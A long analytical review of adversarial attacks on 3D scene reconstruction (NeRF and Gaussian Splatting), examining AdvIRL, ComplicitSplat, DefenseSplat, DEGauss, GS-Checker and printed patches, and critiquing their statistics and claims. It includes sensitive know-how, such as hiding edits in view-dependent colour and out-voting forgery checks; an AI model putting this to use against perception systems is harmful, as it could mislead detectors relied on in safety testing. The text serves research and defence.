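A provider can also clean the photographs before fitting. *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and poisoned images and found that Poison-splat mostly disturbs fine detail. Its defence applies a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version at half the resolution and three sets of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). It then sets all the fine detail to zero and converts the result back into an image. With the simplest wavelet, this replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average, so the checkerboard described above would vanish. The defence also penalises long, thin Gaussians during fitting, because 3DGS tends to use them to reproduce the false textures that remain.

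The table gives averages for eight Tanks and Temples scenes, with Poison-splat at ε = 16/255.

| Photographs | Defence | Time (minutes) | Gaussians (millions) | Memory (GB) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 22.8 | 1.56 | 7.3 | 28.06 |
| Poisoned | None | 31.4 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 24.88 |
| Poisoned | Filter and penalty | 19.3 | 1.01 | 5.9 | 26.42 |
| Clean | Filter and penalty | 18.6 | 0.94 | 5.9 | 27.33 |

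With the defence, a poisoned scene cost less to fit than a clean scene without it. The same was true of time and the number of Gaussians on Mip-NeRF 360, where the defence cut the average fit from 61 to 34 minutes. Image quality recovered only in part, and customers with clean photographs lost 0.7 dB on Tanks and Temples and 0.3 dB on Mip-NeRF 360. In a separate test with stronger attacks, the defence kept memory below the clean level even at ε = 64/255, but the PSNR was only 19.4 dB. (That test also gives 25.0 dB for the defended scenes at 16/255, where the table above has 26.4, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

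The evidence covers a single attack and one variant of it, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge. The variant comes from *RemedyGS*, a 2025 paper on another defence, and favours poisoned images that stay similar to the clean ones. On a synthetic chair, the filter cut memory use from 6.1 to 2.3 gigabytes but barely improved the image, which scored 30.3 dB against 39.1 dB for a clean fit. Neither attack accounts for the filter. An attacker who expected it could maximise the total variation that remains after filtering, which would favour patterns several pixels wide. Such patterns would probably produce fewer Gaussians per photograph, but no experiment has measured how many.

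Adding photographs from other sources is a defence that needs no filter, and it is also the least studied. The main experiments in NeRFail, IPA-NeRF and Poison-splat all use altered photographs throughout the training set. The attack on COLMAP by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing a mixed set, with 60 per cent of the photographs altered. Someone who contributes a few pictures to a public collection of a landmark controls a far smaller share. The closest test of that case is in StealthAttack, where the swapped photograph had no measurable effect on its own.

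## AdvIRL: a claim of black-box attacks in real-world scenarios, examined

An attacker who already holds a fitted scene can edit the model directly, without poisoning any photographs. Nguyen, Ergezer and Green (2024) built such an attack on NeRF in *AdvIRL*. They call it, to their knowledge, the first black-box adversarial framework for NeRF, and write that it enables "effective black-box attacks in real-world scenarios". A workshop on AI for cyber security at the AAAI-25 conference accepted the paper, and its experiments are small, with five scenes and one classifier.

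### Changing a NeRF by trial and error

AdvIRL looks for changes to a NeRF that make an image classifier mislabel the renders. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour the actions that earn higher rewards.

Before the search starts, a public segmentation program, Detectron2, cuts the object out of each photograph, and the software keeps only the cut-outs that the classifier labels correctly. Instant-NGP, the fast NeRF program, then supplies a model of the object without its background. (For two of the scenes, Nguyen and colleagues skipped the segmentation and let the agent alter everything.) Each round of the search then goes as follows:

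1. The agent outputs a change for each of Instant-NGP's roughly 13 million parameters, and the software adds these to the current values.
2. Instant-NGP renders the altered object from several viewpoints.
3. The classifier gives each render a label and a confidence.
4. The software groups the renders by label, computes the average confidence for each label, and turns the result into a reward.

The next round starts from the parameters that the last one left behind, so the changes accumulate.

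The classifier is a version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP compares an image with the text of every label on a list and converts the similarities into confidences that add up to 100 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because they could supply any labels. The confidences therefore depend on the list, and when it has hundreds of labels, one may rank first with a confidence of only 15 per cent.

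Nguyen and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that keeps each update to the agent's behaviour small. Their settings are unusual in that the agent updates after every two attempts and the gradient for each update has a maximum length of 0.00001. They explain that memory was limited and that small updates prevent instability. But two rewards provide very little information about 13 million parameters. In AdvSplat, which queries the reconstruction model itself, Qiao and colleagues searched only 55,296 coefficients and still used 80 model runs per step. It is therefore unclear how much of AdvIRL's effect came from learning and how much from accumulated random changes. A run with random changes of the same size would answer this, but the paper has no baseline.

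### The reward has a wrong sign

The reward formula is

$$R = \theta_0\cdot\text{Target} - \theta_1\cdot\text{True} - \theta_2\cdot\text{MSE}(X, X^{adv})$$

where Target is the classifier's confidence in the label the attacker wants, True is its confidence in the correct label, and the last term is the squared error between the original images X and the altered ones. The printed weights are θ₀ = 100, θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 0.00005.

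The formula already subtracts the True term, so a negative θ₁ adds it to the reward. As printed, the formula gives the agent a higher reward when the classifier is more confident in the correct label, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants.

In a targeted attack the error hardly matters, because the Target term is a hundred times larger. If the agent moves ten percentage points of confidence from "truck" to "cannon", the reward rises by 9.9 with the printed sign and by 10.1 with the correct one. An untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, has no target class. If the Target term is then zero, the printed formula rewards the agent for leaving the object recognisable.

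Nguyen and colleagues probably used a different reward from the one they printed. The project page for *AdvIRL* has a diagram with a simpler reward, the probability that the image does not belong to the true class, which has the right sign. The page also links to the code, where readers can check which reward the experiments used. Anyone reimplementing the attack should check the sign there first rather than rely on the printed formula alone.

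A bigger problem is that the penalty on visible changes gives the agent almost no reason to keep them small, although Nguyen and colleagues write that the weights prevent extreme alterations. With pixel values from 0 to 255, one extra percentage point of confidence in the target adds as much reward as a squared error of 20,000 takes away. An image with that much error has a PSNR of about 5 dB and would look nothing like the original. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the penalty can never exceed 0.00005. The paper sets no perturbation budget and reports no PSNR or LPIPS for the altered scenes, so the pictures are the only evidence of how visible the changes are.

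The way the software averages confidence may also have misdirected the agent. For each label, the software stores the number of images that received it and their average confidence. If Target is that average, one image labelled "cannon" with 70 per cent confidence earns a reward of 70, while 15 such images at 40 per cent earn only 40. For one attack, on a statue of a horse, Nguyen and colleagues added the number of successful images to the reward. That attack finished in less than a day, whereas targeted attacks took two days on average, on a workstation with two graphics cards. They suggest that the new reward made the attack faster.

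### Results on five scenes

Four of the scenes come from Tanks and Temples, and the group took its own photographs of the banana. The table lists each result, with its denominator where the paper reports one.

| Scene | Label wanted | Images mislabelled as intended | Confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse (whole scene) | Any wrong label | 14 of 20 (13 "boathouse", 1 "church") | 23% on average for "boathouse", 18% for "church" |
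| Lighthouse (whole scene) | Boathouse | No count | 20% on average, 50% in the example shown |
| Train (whole scene) | Any wrong label | 20 of 20 | 4–37% |
| Horse | Any wrong label | 20 of 20 | 3–70% |
| Horse | Triceratops | 8 of 20 | Not given |
| Truck | Cannon | 15 of 20 | 15–70% |
| Banana | "Slug" in the abstract, "flatworm" in the results | No count | 35–75% |

The two perfect scores are the least informative rows. A classifier will also mislabel an object if its image is badly degraded, which may have happened to the train. Its labels were scattered (breakwater, megalith, couch), the confidences were low, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the noise significantly changed its edges and lettering. There is also no count of how many unaltered renders CLIP labelled correctly, so it might have made some of the errors without the attack.

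The truck is much better evidence. Random damage is unlikely to give 15 of 20 images the one label the attacker chose. It could more plausibly explain the boathouse result, because the untargeted attack had already pushed 13 images to that label before Nguyen and colleagues made it the target.

### How much 20 images can show

A success rate from 20 images is imprecise even under ideal conditions. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share p̂ out of n:

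$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval (z = 1.96) is 53 to 89 per cent for 15 out of 20, and 22 to 61 per cent for 8 out of 20. The intervals overlap, so these results don't establish that the truck was easier to disguise than the horse.

The formula assumes that the images are independent trials, like 20 tosses of a coin. These images are all renders of one altered object. If a false texture on the side of the truck fools CLIP from one angle, it will probably do so from a few degrees further round, so the second image adds little new information. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size,

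$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two images. Nobody has measured ρ for AdvIRL, but even a modest 0.2 would reduce 20 images to the equivalent of about four. The interval for the truck would then run from 31 to 95 per cent.

Even that wider range would apply only to other views of the same altered truck. Estimating how often the attack works on a new object requires counting objects rather than images, and the paper gives image counts for targeted attacks on two objects.

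The choice of viewpoints is also a problem, because the agent's reward comes from a set of renders, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether the 20 images they counted come from the same viewpoints. If they do, the scores measure how well the agent did on the views it was trained on. The paper includes extra pictures of the truck and the train from other angles and distances, but gives no success rate for them.

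### The same group's white-box study

An earlier study from the same department suggests this could matter a great deal. Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, altered photographs, fitted a 3DGS scene to them and counted how often CLIP still recognised the object in the renders. They used eight everyday objects, with 35 photographs of each for fitting and about six camera positions held out for testing.

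Their attack is a version of projected gradient descent that changes only the object, so it needs the classifier's gradients. With M as a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, each step is

$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}_{0,255}\left((1-M)\odot x_0 + M\odot\left(x_n + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)\right)\right)$$

where x₀ is the original photograph, J is the classifier's error and η is the step size. The clipping keeps pixel values valid but does not keep them close to the original, so the formula places no limit on the total change. The loop stops early only once the error exceeds 20, which corresponds to a confidence in the correct label of about two in a billion. Zeybey and colleagues describe the noise as nearly imperceptible.

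The table shows how often CLIP's first choice was correct, averaged over the objects, and how often the correct label was among its first five choices after the attack.

| Images | First choice correct, clean | First choice correct, attacked | In first five, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Renders from the 35 fitting viewpoints | 95.4% | 12.5% | 35.1% |
| Renders from held-out viewpoints | 91.2% | 35.4% | 80.0% |

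The attack weakened at each stage. It nearly disappeared for the fire hydrant, which CLIP recognised in 9 per cent of the renders from the fitting viewpoints but 83 per cent of those from the held-out ones. The attack on the couch failed from both sets of viewpoints (80 and 83 per cent recognised) because the mask covered only one of the two couches in the scene.

Even so, more of the attack survived than NeRFail's experiments would suggest. In those experiments, refitting a NeRF to separately perturbed images removed almost all of the effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Zeybey and colleagues allowed much larger changes. They also used fewer photographs, so less of the noise averages out. Direction-dependent colour may also have preserved some of the noise at the fitting viewpoints, which would be consistent with the gap between the second and third rows.

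AdvIRL might do better at new viewpoints because it alters the 3D model itself, so every render shows the same altered object. But the agent could still find changes that work only from the angles it is rewarded for. The earlier study measured the drop, with a clean baseline and results for each object. AdvIRL would be much easier to judge if it had done the same.

### What is black-box, and what would be real-world

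The attacker in AdvIRL knows nothing about the classifier's internals but can overwrite every parameter of the NeRF, whereas Zeybey and colleagues' attacker has the classifier's weights but can change only photographs.

AdvIRL is therefore black-box towards CLIP but not towards the NeRF. The title's phrase "attacks on 3D NeRF models" is misleading, because the NeRF correctly renders whatever parameters it receives and the classifier is what fails. AdvIRL may well be the first method to search a NeRF's own parameters using only a classifier's outputs. Wu, Feng and Huang had already used poisoned photographs in 2023 to attack a reconstruction model without access to its weights.

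The claim of "real-world scenarios" has less support. Nguyen and colleagues state that they focus on digital attacks, and they rendered every image in the experiments on their own computers. They also don't explain how the altered NeRF would reach a victim. *ComplicitSplat* (2025), which hides camouflage in 3DGS scenes to mislead detectors, also depends on getting a file to the victim.

The applications that Nguyen and colleagues mention don't fill this gap. One is a virtual-reality course for first responders, in which an attack might spoil the training by introducing imperceptible distortions. But the trainees look at the scene themselves, so CLIP's labels are irrelevant to them, and distortions they can't perceive wouldn't disrupt their training. Another is self-driving cars. A car's cameras photograph the actual truck on the road, so a NeRF of that truck on someone else's computer doesn't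 affect the car.

The altered truck could in principle serve as the design for a physical one, but Nguyen and colleagues did not print anything or photograph it. Their renders vary the angle and distance but keep the lighting of the original photographs, although they list lighting among the difficulties of real-world attacks. The agent can change density and colour, but a printed covering reproduces only colour.

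CLIP's weights are public, and Zeybey and colleagues used the gradients of another version of it. Like AdvSplat, AdvIRL is useful only against a private model, where each render would be a request to someone else's service. The paper doesn't report how many renders the attack used. If a round lasted ten seconds and produced 20 images, two days would require about 350,000 requests. The service would also have to return confidences, because the reward depends on them.

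AdvIRL has advantages over the alternatives. It needs no surrogate model, so its success doesn't depend on two models sharing weaknesses. In principle it works with any classifier that returns labels and confidences. Nguyen and colleagues go further and call the noise itself "transferable", but they never tested the altered scenes on a second classifier, which would have taken minutes.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose using the altered scenes to train more robust classifiers. This is the most natural use for the scenes, because developers have full control over their own 3D models and can query their classifier without limit. A single altered scene also provides training images from any number of angles. The paper includes no such training run, and the time required would be an obstacle. At two days each, a thousand targeted scenes would occupy one workstation for about five and a half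 years. Nguyen and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to the parameters that matter most, which should shorten the search.

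## ComplicitSplat: tampered scene files that mislead object detectors

AdvIRL does not address how an altered scene would reach a victim. *ComplicitSplat*, by Matthew Hull's group at Georgia Tech and the Technology Innovation Institute, proposes one way. People share 3DGS scenes online as ordinary files, often without the photographs used to build them. An attacker could download a scene, change how an object in it looks from certain angles, and upload the result. Developers who then render the scene to train or test perception software would get images in which, for example, a parked car looks like grass from overhead.

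As with GaussTrap, the people at risk are those who have only the downloaded file. The survey *Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (2026) notes that the format presents few technical barriers to an attacker.

The August and September 2025 versions of *ComplicitSplat* assume an attacker who replaces some of the photographs used to fit the scene. In the latest revision, the attacker starts from a finished scene and needs neither the photographs nor access to the original fit. The results below come from that revision.

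### Colour that depends on the viewing angle

A 3DGS file describes the colour of each Gaussian with spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth functions of direction. The colour seen along the direction **d** is a weighted sum of them:

$$c(\mathbf{d}) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\sum_{m=-\ell}^{\ell} k_{\ell m}\,Y_{\ell m}(\mathbf{d})$$

The functions Y are the same for every Gaussian, and the file stores the coefficients k. A sum up to order L has (L + 1)² coefficients for each colour channel, so order 2 needs 9, or 27 for red, green and blue together. The single order-0 function is constant, while the higher orders let the colour vary with direction. 3DGS normally uses this variation for highlights and reflections.

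An attacker can use the same coefficients to give a surface two appearances. Suppose the red value of a Gaussian is 0.2 + 0.6u², where u is the sine of the camera's elevation, which order 2 can express. A camera at ground level sees 0.2 and a camera directly overhead sees 0.8. The value rises gradually in between, reaching 0.35 at an elevation of 30 degrees and 0.65 at 60 degrees. Because low-order functions can't change abruptly, a hidden appearance tends to be partly visible from neighbouring views.

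An attacker can also hide a change without directional colour by recolouring Gaussians that are visible only from above, such as those on a car's roof, which leaves the view from the pavement unchanged. Hull's group tested how much the attack depends on directional colour by repeating the grass edit with lower orders. They measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds the object and falls when it raises false alarms. At order 0, where colour cannot vary with direction, five of the six detectors had an AP on the attacked car within 0.02 of their AP at order 2. The sixth, DETR, did better at order 0, with an AP of 0.20 instead of 0.11.

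Refitting a scene without directional colour would therefore not remove the attack. The group argues that spherical harmonics are still needed to keep the other views looking normal. That may be true of a stop sign, whose face is visible from many angles. But the test covered only views from the attacked region, so it did not measure how well the edit stays hidden at order 0.

### Editing the scene with an image generator

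The attacker begins by choosing a region of viewpoints, for example all camera directions within a certain angle of straight down. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The software renders about 25 views from inside the region.
2. FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, edits the object in each view according to a text prompt, such as one that turns the car's surface into grass.
3. The software resumes fitting the scene, for up to 20,000 steps, with the edited pictures as the targets inside the region and renders of the untouched scene as the targets elsewhere.
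4. It refreshes the edited pictures periodically as the fit proceeds.

In outline, the fit minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{c\in C_{\text{adv}}} D\big(I_\theta(c),\,\tilde{x}_c\big) + \beta\sum_{c\in C_{\text{benign}}} D\big(I_\theta(c),\,I_0(c)\big)$$

where I_θ(c) is the current render from viewpoint c, x̃_c is the edited picture, I_0(c) is a render of the original scene, and D is the fitting error. The group sets α between 10 and 25 and β to 1, so that the few edited views can compete with the many normal ones. No detector appears in the formula.

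The second term keeps the edit inside the chosen region. When the group removed it from an attack on a horse, the LPIPS difference between the original and views just outside the region rose from 0.065 to 0.363. The tampered file's normal views still differ from the original. Across eight scenes, they scored between 25.4 and 39.6 dB against it, with the car at 26.1 dB. Someone who has the original could notice a difference of that size, but most people who download a scene have nothing to compare it with.

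An attack takes about 36 minutes on one H200, a data-centre graphics card, whereas StealthAttack took the group nearly three hours per scene. The attack sends no queries to the victim's system, so it avoids the request limits that would hinder AdvSplat.

### Results on six detectors

Hull's group rendered the tampered scenes and ran six detectors on them: four versions of the fast detector YOLO, the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, and the transformer DETR. The attack used none of these detectors. The test object was either a car seen from overhead or a stop sign seen from the ground, both computer-generated.

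The attack succeeds in a view if the detector finds the object in the clean scene, with a confidence of at least 0.5, but not in the tampered one. For each detector, the table gives the number of successes out of the views in which it found the object in the clean scene.

| Detector | Car as grass | Car as road | Stop sign as clock | Stop sign as soccer ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54 of 126 (43%) | 14 of 126 (11%) | 59 of 123 (48%) | 24 of 123 (20%) |
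| YOLOv5 | 77 of 119 (65%) | 37 of 119 (31%) | 58 of 120 (48%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| YOLOv8 | 49 of 50 (98%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 68 of 117 (58%) | 56 of 117 (48%) |
| YOLOv11 | 53 of 92 (58%) | 75 of 92 (82%) | 72 of 114 (63%) | 59 of 114 (52%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 57 of 65 (88%) | 58 of 65 (89%) | 88 of 105 (84%) | 49 of 105 (47%) |
| DETR | 43 of 57 (75%) | 24 of 57 (42%) | 69 of 128 (54%) | 49 of 128 (38%) |
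| All six | 333 of 509 (65.4%) | 258 of 509 (50.7%) | 414 of 707 (58.6%) | 285 of 707 (40.3%) |

The individual rates range from 11 to 100 per cent, which the pooled rates in the last row don't show. The pooled rates also give most weight to the detectors that were best at finding the clean car, with YOLOv3 contributing 126 views and YOLOv8 only 50. An unweighted average of the six rates would be 71 per cent for grass and 59 per cent for road, while the stop-sign figures would hardly change.

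YOLOv8's perfect score on the road edit is less impressive because it had found the clean car in under a third of the overhead views. The six detectors found it in 52.8 per cent of those views on average. All six were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, which may have prepared them poorly for aerial views.

At the viewpoints that the image generator had edited, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time against the YOLO detectors, 97 per cent against Faster R-CNN and 93 per cent against DETR, on 23 to 30 views each. The lower rates in the table come from a larger set of test viewpoints, so twenty-five edited pictures evidently don't determine how the object looks from everywhere in the region. Distance mattered less, as the grass edit lowered the average AP by between 0.19 and 0.30 at every camera height from 12 to 30 metres.

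The group reports a 95 per cent interval of 61 to 70 per cent for the grass edit but warns that such intervals are probably too narrow. As with AdvIRL, neighbouring views are alike and there are few objects.

### A car that looks like grass is not a fooled detector

*ComplicitSplat* presents these results as an attack that generalises across detectors. The attack does generalise, but only because it changes what the render shows. If the render shows grass where the car was, a detector that reports no car is correct. The same goes for a stop sign that has become a clock. The scoring counts both as successes for the attacker, although a human viewer would often give the same answers.

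A control experiment supports this reading. Before putting the edits into 3D, the group ran the six detectors on the image generator's flat pictures, and all six missed the object every time. The 3D part of the attack carries the edited content into the scene file but does not find a weakness that the detectors share, so the results provide little evidence about how robust any of them is.

*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, June 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, shows the difference between replacing an object and fooling a detector. It describes two attacks, DAGGER and CLOAK, the 

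forerunner of ComplicitSplat. For CLOAK, the researchers rendered a car from 210 angles, with its normal paint in 110 views, a road texture in the 80 overhead views and a stop sign in 20 views from behind, then fitted a 3DGS scene to the mixture. YOLOv8 missed the car in 78 of the 80 overhead views. The paper gives no count for the clean car from those angles, and YOLOv8 did poorly on the later overhead views, which suggests that it might have missed the clean car in many of these anyway.

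DAGGER needs the detector's weights. It applies projected gradient descent to the colour coefficients of the car's Gaussians, following the detector's gradients towards a wrong label. After 11 steps, Faster R-CNN labelled the car a person with more than 70 per cent confidence. The picture contained no person, so this was a real detector failure, but Hull and colleagues demonstrated it only on the model that had supplied the gradients. ComplicitSplat needs no access to the detector because it replaces the content to be detected.

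The road edit is harder to classify. It keeps the outline of the car, and a person would probably still notice a car-shaped piece of asphalt. The rates for this edit vary most, from 11 per cent for YOLOv3 to 100 per cent for YOLOv8, so some detectors may rely on surface texture more than others. The paper doesn't include a test with human viewers, which would show how many of the misses are detector errors.

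Replaced content can still do harm. If a scene's labels place a car where the render shows grass, a developer might train a detector on the mislabeled images, or blame the detector for missing the car in a safety test. The group only ran existing detectors on the renders. They did not train a model on tampered scenes or test a robot in one, and they leave planning and control to future work.

### What "real-world captures" means

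The researchers modelled some of the clean scenes in Blender, a graphics program, reconstructed others from their own photographs of real objects using consumer software, and downloaded the rest from public repositories. "Real-world" describes where the clean scene came from. The photographs show an unaltered object, and the attacker changed the scene file afterwards.

One captured scene, a blue car, has results for all six detectors. Their average AP fell from 0.55 to 0.35, compared with 0.53 to 0.20 for the grass edit on a computer-generated car. Faster R-CNN dropped from 0.41 to 0.01, but YOLOv3 only from 0.82 to 0.70. The method therefore works despite the imperfect geometry and uneven lighting of an actual reconstruction, which matters because most shared scenes are reconstructions.

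ComplicitSplat is a digital attack, and its threat model excludes printed objects that someone photographs again. The 2025 version of the paper was less carefully worded, with a figure caption that refers to a "real-world physical attack" on a model car.

### Two defences built for other attacks

Hull's group tried two published defences. One was DefenseSplat, which Qiao and colleagues built to filter Poison-splat's fine texture out of photographs. The group rendered the tampered scene, filtered the renders, and fitted a new scene to them. The other was *DEGauss*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, which perturbs a scene's Gaussians before its owner releases it so that later edits go wrong. *AdLift* (2025) has the same aim.

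The table gives the percentage of views in which the detectors found the intended object, averaged over the six.

| Edit | Clean | Attacked | With DefenseSplat | With DEGauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 52.8 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 0.1 |
| Car as road | 52.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
| Stop sign as clock | 82.5 | 26.3 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| Stop sign as soccer ball | 82.5 | 28.8 | 46.7 | 57.1 |
| Chair as flooring | 82.4 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
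| Horse as zebra | 64.4 | 34.6 | 32.6 | 42.9 |
| Average | 70.1 | 25.6 | 28.3 | 26.7 |

On average, DefenseSplat recovered 6.1 per cent of the detections lost to the attack and DEGauss 2.5 per cent. Both did better on the stop sign. For the clock, DEGauss recovered 29 per cent of the lost detections and DefenseSplat 11 per cent. For the soccer ball, DEGauss recovered 53 per cent and DefenseSplat 33 per cent.

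DefenseSplat's poor average is unsurprising, because its filter does not remove coarse content such as a car-sized patch of grass. DEGauss has a low average mainly because of the two car edits, where detection almost disappeared. On the other four edits together, it recovered about 26 per cent. DEGauss's perturbation may have made the car harder to detect, but the table has no figures for DEGauss on unattacked scenes to check this.

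The defence test on the stop sign also starts from a lower detection rate than the attack results imply. If the detectors found the clean sign in 82.5 per cent of views and the soccer-ball edit removed 40.3 per cent of those detections, they should still find it in about 49 per cent of views. The defence test starts from 28.8 per cent, possibly because it used a stronger run of the attack. Measured from 49 per cent, DefenseSplat would have recovered none of the lost detections and DEGauss about a quarter.

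Neither defence had public code, so the group wrote its own versions. Its DefenseSplat reduced the number of Gaussians at least as much as the original on the scenes checked. The check on DEGauss is less reassuring, because the group's version did worse than the published one on six of the nine scores for disrupting edits. The group points out that its version is no stronger than the original and concludes that a weak defence does not explain the attack's success. This does not follow, because a version weaker than the original would make the attack look more effective than it is.

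Some independent evidence suggests that DEGauss offers limited protection in general. *GuardMarkGS* (2026), which combines ownership tracing with a deterrent to editing, tested DEGauss against GaussianEditor, a common editing program. DEGauss lowered the score for how well the edited scene matched the text prompt only from 0.274 to 0.271.

### Would signatures and provenance checks stop it?

Software distributors already use digital signatures to detect tampered downloads. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, and the user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. If a scene file were signed this way, changing one coefficient of one Gaussian would make the check fail. A developer who accepts only scenes signed by publishers they trust would reject a copy that someone else had altered.

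Signing scene files is a good defense against the attack as *ComplicitSplat* frames it, and it takes little effort. It doesn't help if the attacker publishes the scene under their own name, or if a trustworthy publisher unknowingly fitted the scene to poisoned photographs, because a signature identifies the signer but doesn't verify the content. Anyone who compresses or crops a scene, even for honest reasons, also breaks the original signature and has to add their own, so the user has to trust that person as well.

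Watermarks, which hide an identifying message in the Gaussians, can survive some edits that break a signature, but they are less dependable against this kind of attack. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) report in *RDSplat* that editing with diffusion models, the usual type of image generator, easily erases existing 3DGS watermarks.

A user without a signature or a watermark to check can look for traces of editing. *GS-Checker* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2025; presented at the AAAI conference in 2026) describes a method that needs only the suspect file. It renders the scene from many viewpoints and runs an existing image-forgery detector on each picture. It then labels a Gaussian as forged if most of the pictures that include it place it in an area the detector flagged. Finally, it compares the doubtful Gaussians with the ones it is sure about, using their position, size, opacity and colour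 coefficients.

On 11 tampered scenes, the areas it marked matched the true ones with an F1 score of 0.95 for inserted objects, 0.90 for modified ones and 0.78 for removed ones. (F1 balances missed areas against false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) There is less evidence on false alarms, because only one untouched scene is shown.

The vote is poorly suited to detecting ComplicitSplat. Suppose a user renders 100 views and the edit is visible in 20 of them. Even if the forgery detector flags all 20, the other 80 can outvote them, leaving the Gaussians initially classed as authentic. The later comparison of colour coefficients might still catch them, because a surface that changes from green to grey between viewpoints needs unusual values. Han and colleagues did not test edits confined to a few viewpoints.

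*GaussTrace* (Han, Luo and Wan, 2026) instead helps an owner who finds several versions of a scene online work out which came from which. The software summarises the Gaussians in each file statistically, simulates common edits such as deleting or recolouring Gaussians, and gives the results to GPT-5, a language model, which infers the family tree. On a set of 44 files, the inferred links scored 0.890 out of 1 for agreement with the true ones, and 0.795 after 20 per cent unrelated files were added. The best older method adapted for comparison scored 0.470. The software can show that one file descends from another, but a developer with a single download has nothing to compare it with, and a descendant is not necessarily malicious.

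A simpler check is to render the car from every side, including from above. The edit has to be plainly visible from the attacked region to hide the object, so a developer who does this will see a car covered in grass. For a large collection, software could flag any labelled object that detectors find from most angles but consistently miss from one region. Ordinary blind spots, such as YOLOv8's for overhead views, would trigger false alarms, so someone would still have to look at the flagged views.

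## Printed patches and physical objects: why leaving the computer is harder

An attacker who can't alter the victim's files can still alter the scene, for instance by putting up a sticker where the victim will take photographs. Horváth and Józsa (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, call this the most practical way to attack a neural network, because outsiders rarely have access to the image-processing pipeline. They designed small patches that change what a generalizable NeRF renders, and wrote that such patches "could be robust enough to be used in real world applications". But they tested the patches only in simulation, without printing or photographing any.

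### Patches that add or remove objects

Horváth and Józsa's white-box attack on IBRNet aims to produce a particular false picture, whereas NeRFool makes a render as wrong as possible. The researchers rendered a scene from a chosen viewpoint and edited the result by hand, deleting an object, changing its shape or adding a new one. They then used IBRNet's gradients to alter the source photographs until the render came close to the edited picture. They tested ten scenes and repeated each attack ten times.

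They altered the photograph in two ways. One added faint noise to the whole photograph, with ε = 0.01 (about 2.5 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The other put a square patch 2, 5, 10 or 20 pixels wide in the middle, in which pixels could take any value. The edits lay away from the patch, so a successful patch had to change a part of the render it did not cover.

The table gives results for ten source views and 20-pixel patches. Both scores measure how closely the render matches the attacker's edited picture, so here a lower distance and a higher PSNR mean a stronger attack.

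| Photographs altered | Distance, noise | Distance, patch | PSNR, noise | PSNR, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 19.75 | 18.43 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 21.83 | 21.60 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 24.72 | 24.33 |

Horváth and Józsa count an attack as successful if the distance falls below 0.015 and as unsuccessful if it stays above 0.020. By that rule, both kinds of attack worked when all ten photographs were altered and failed when only two were. This supports the idea that untouched photographs protect a generalizable NeRF. The NeRFool experiments could not show this because they altered every source view.

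The case of four photographs is less clear. Horváth and Józsa write that patches generally worked if at least four of the ten photographs contained one, but 0.017 lies between their two thresholds. The table also has no row for unaltered photographs. A render with no attack would already match most of the edited picture, because the two differ only in a small area.

Horváth and Józsa acknowledge two differences from a real attack. The patch stays in the centre of every photograph wherever the camera stands, and the software optimises the patch separately for each photograph. A sticker on a wall would move across the frame as the camera moved and would have the same design in every photograph. The experiment therefore did not test their conclusion that the position and viewing angle of the patches had little effect.

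### One surface has to serve every camera

A colour patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 values. With ten photographs, the digital attacker can set 12,000 of them and tune each patch to its own photograph. Someone who puts up a sticker has a single design. If **p** is that design, W_i(**p**) is how it appears in photograph i, and A measures the damage to the reconstruction, then

$$\max_{\mathbf{p}} A\big(W_1(\mathbf{p}),\dots,W_N(\mathbf{p})\big)\ \le\ \max_{\mathbf{q}_1,\dots,\mathbf{q}_N} A\big(\mathbf{q}_1,\dots,\mathbf{q}_N\big)$$

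where **q**_i is any patch that a digital attacker could paste into the same area of photograph i. The inequality always holds, because the digital attacker could paste in exactly what the cameras would have seen. The digital attacker can also choose ten patches that no single object could produce, so the gap may be large.

Extra photographs make an attack with a printed sticker harder, whereas in NeRFool, more source views gave the attacker more pixels to alter. An extra photograph of the sticker gives the attacker nothing new to adjust, and the same design has to work for one more camera. A photograph that doesn't show the sticker is an unaltered view.

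A sticker is also a real part of the scene, so a correct reconstruction includes it. A flat matt print looks consistent from different positions, which is the kind of surface reconstruction software is designed for. Some digital attacks depend on inconsistency. The attack on COLMAP in *PoInit-of-View*, for example, makes the edges in altered photographs disagree with those in unaltered ones, which a matt print can't do. To count as an attack on the reconstruction, the sticker has to distort something beyond its own borders, and do so more than an ordinary sticker of the same size would.

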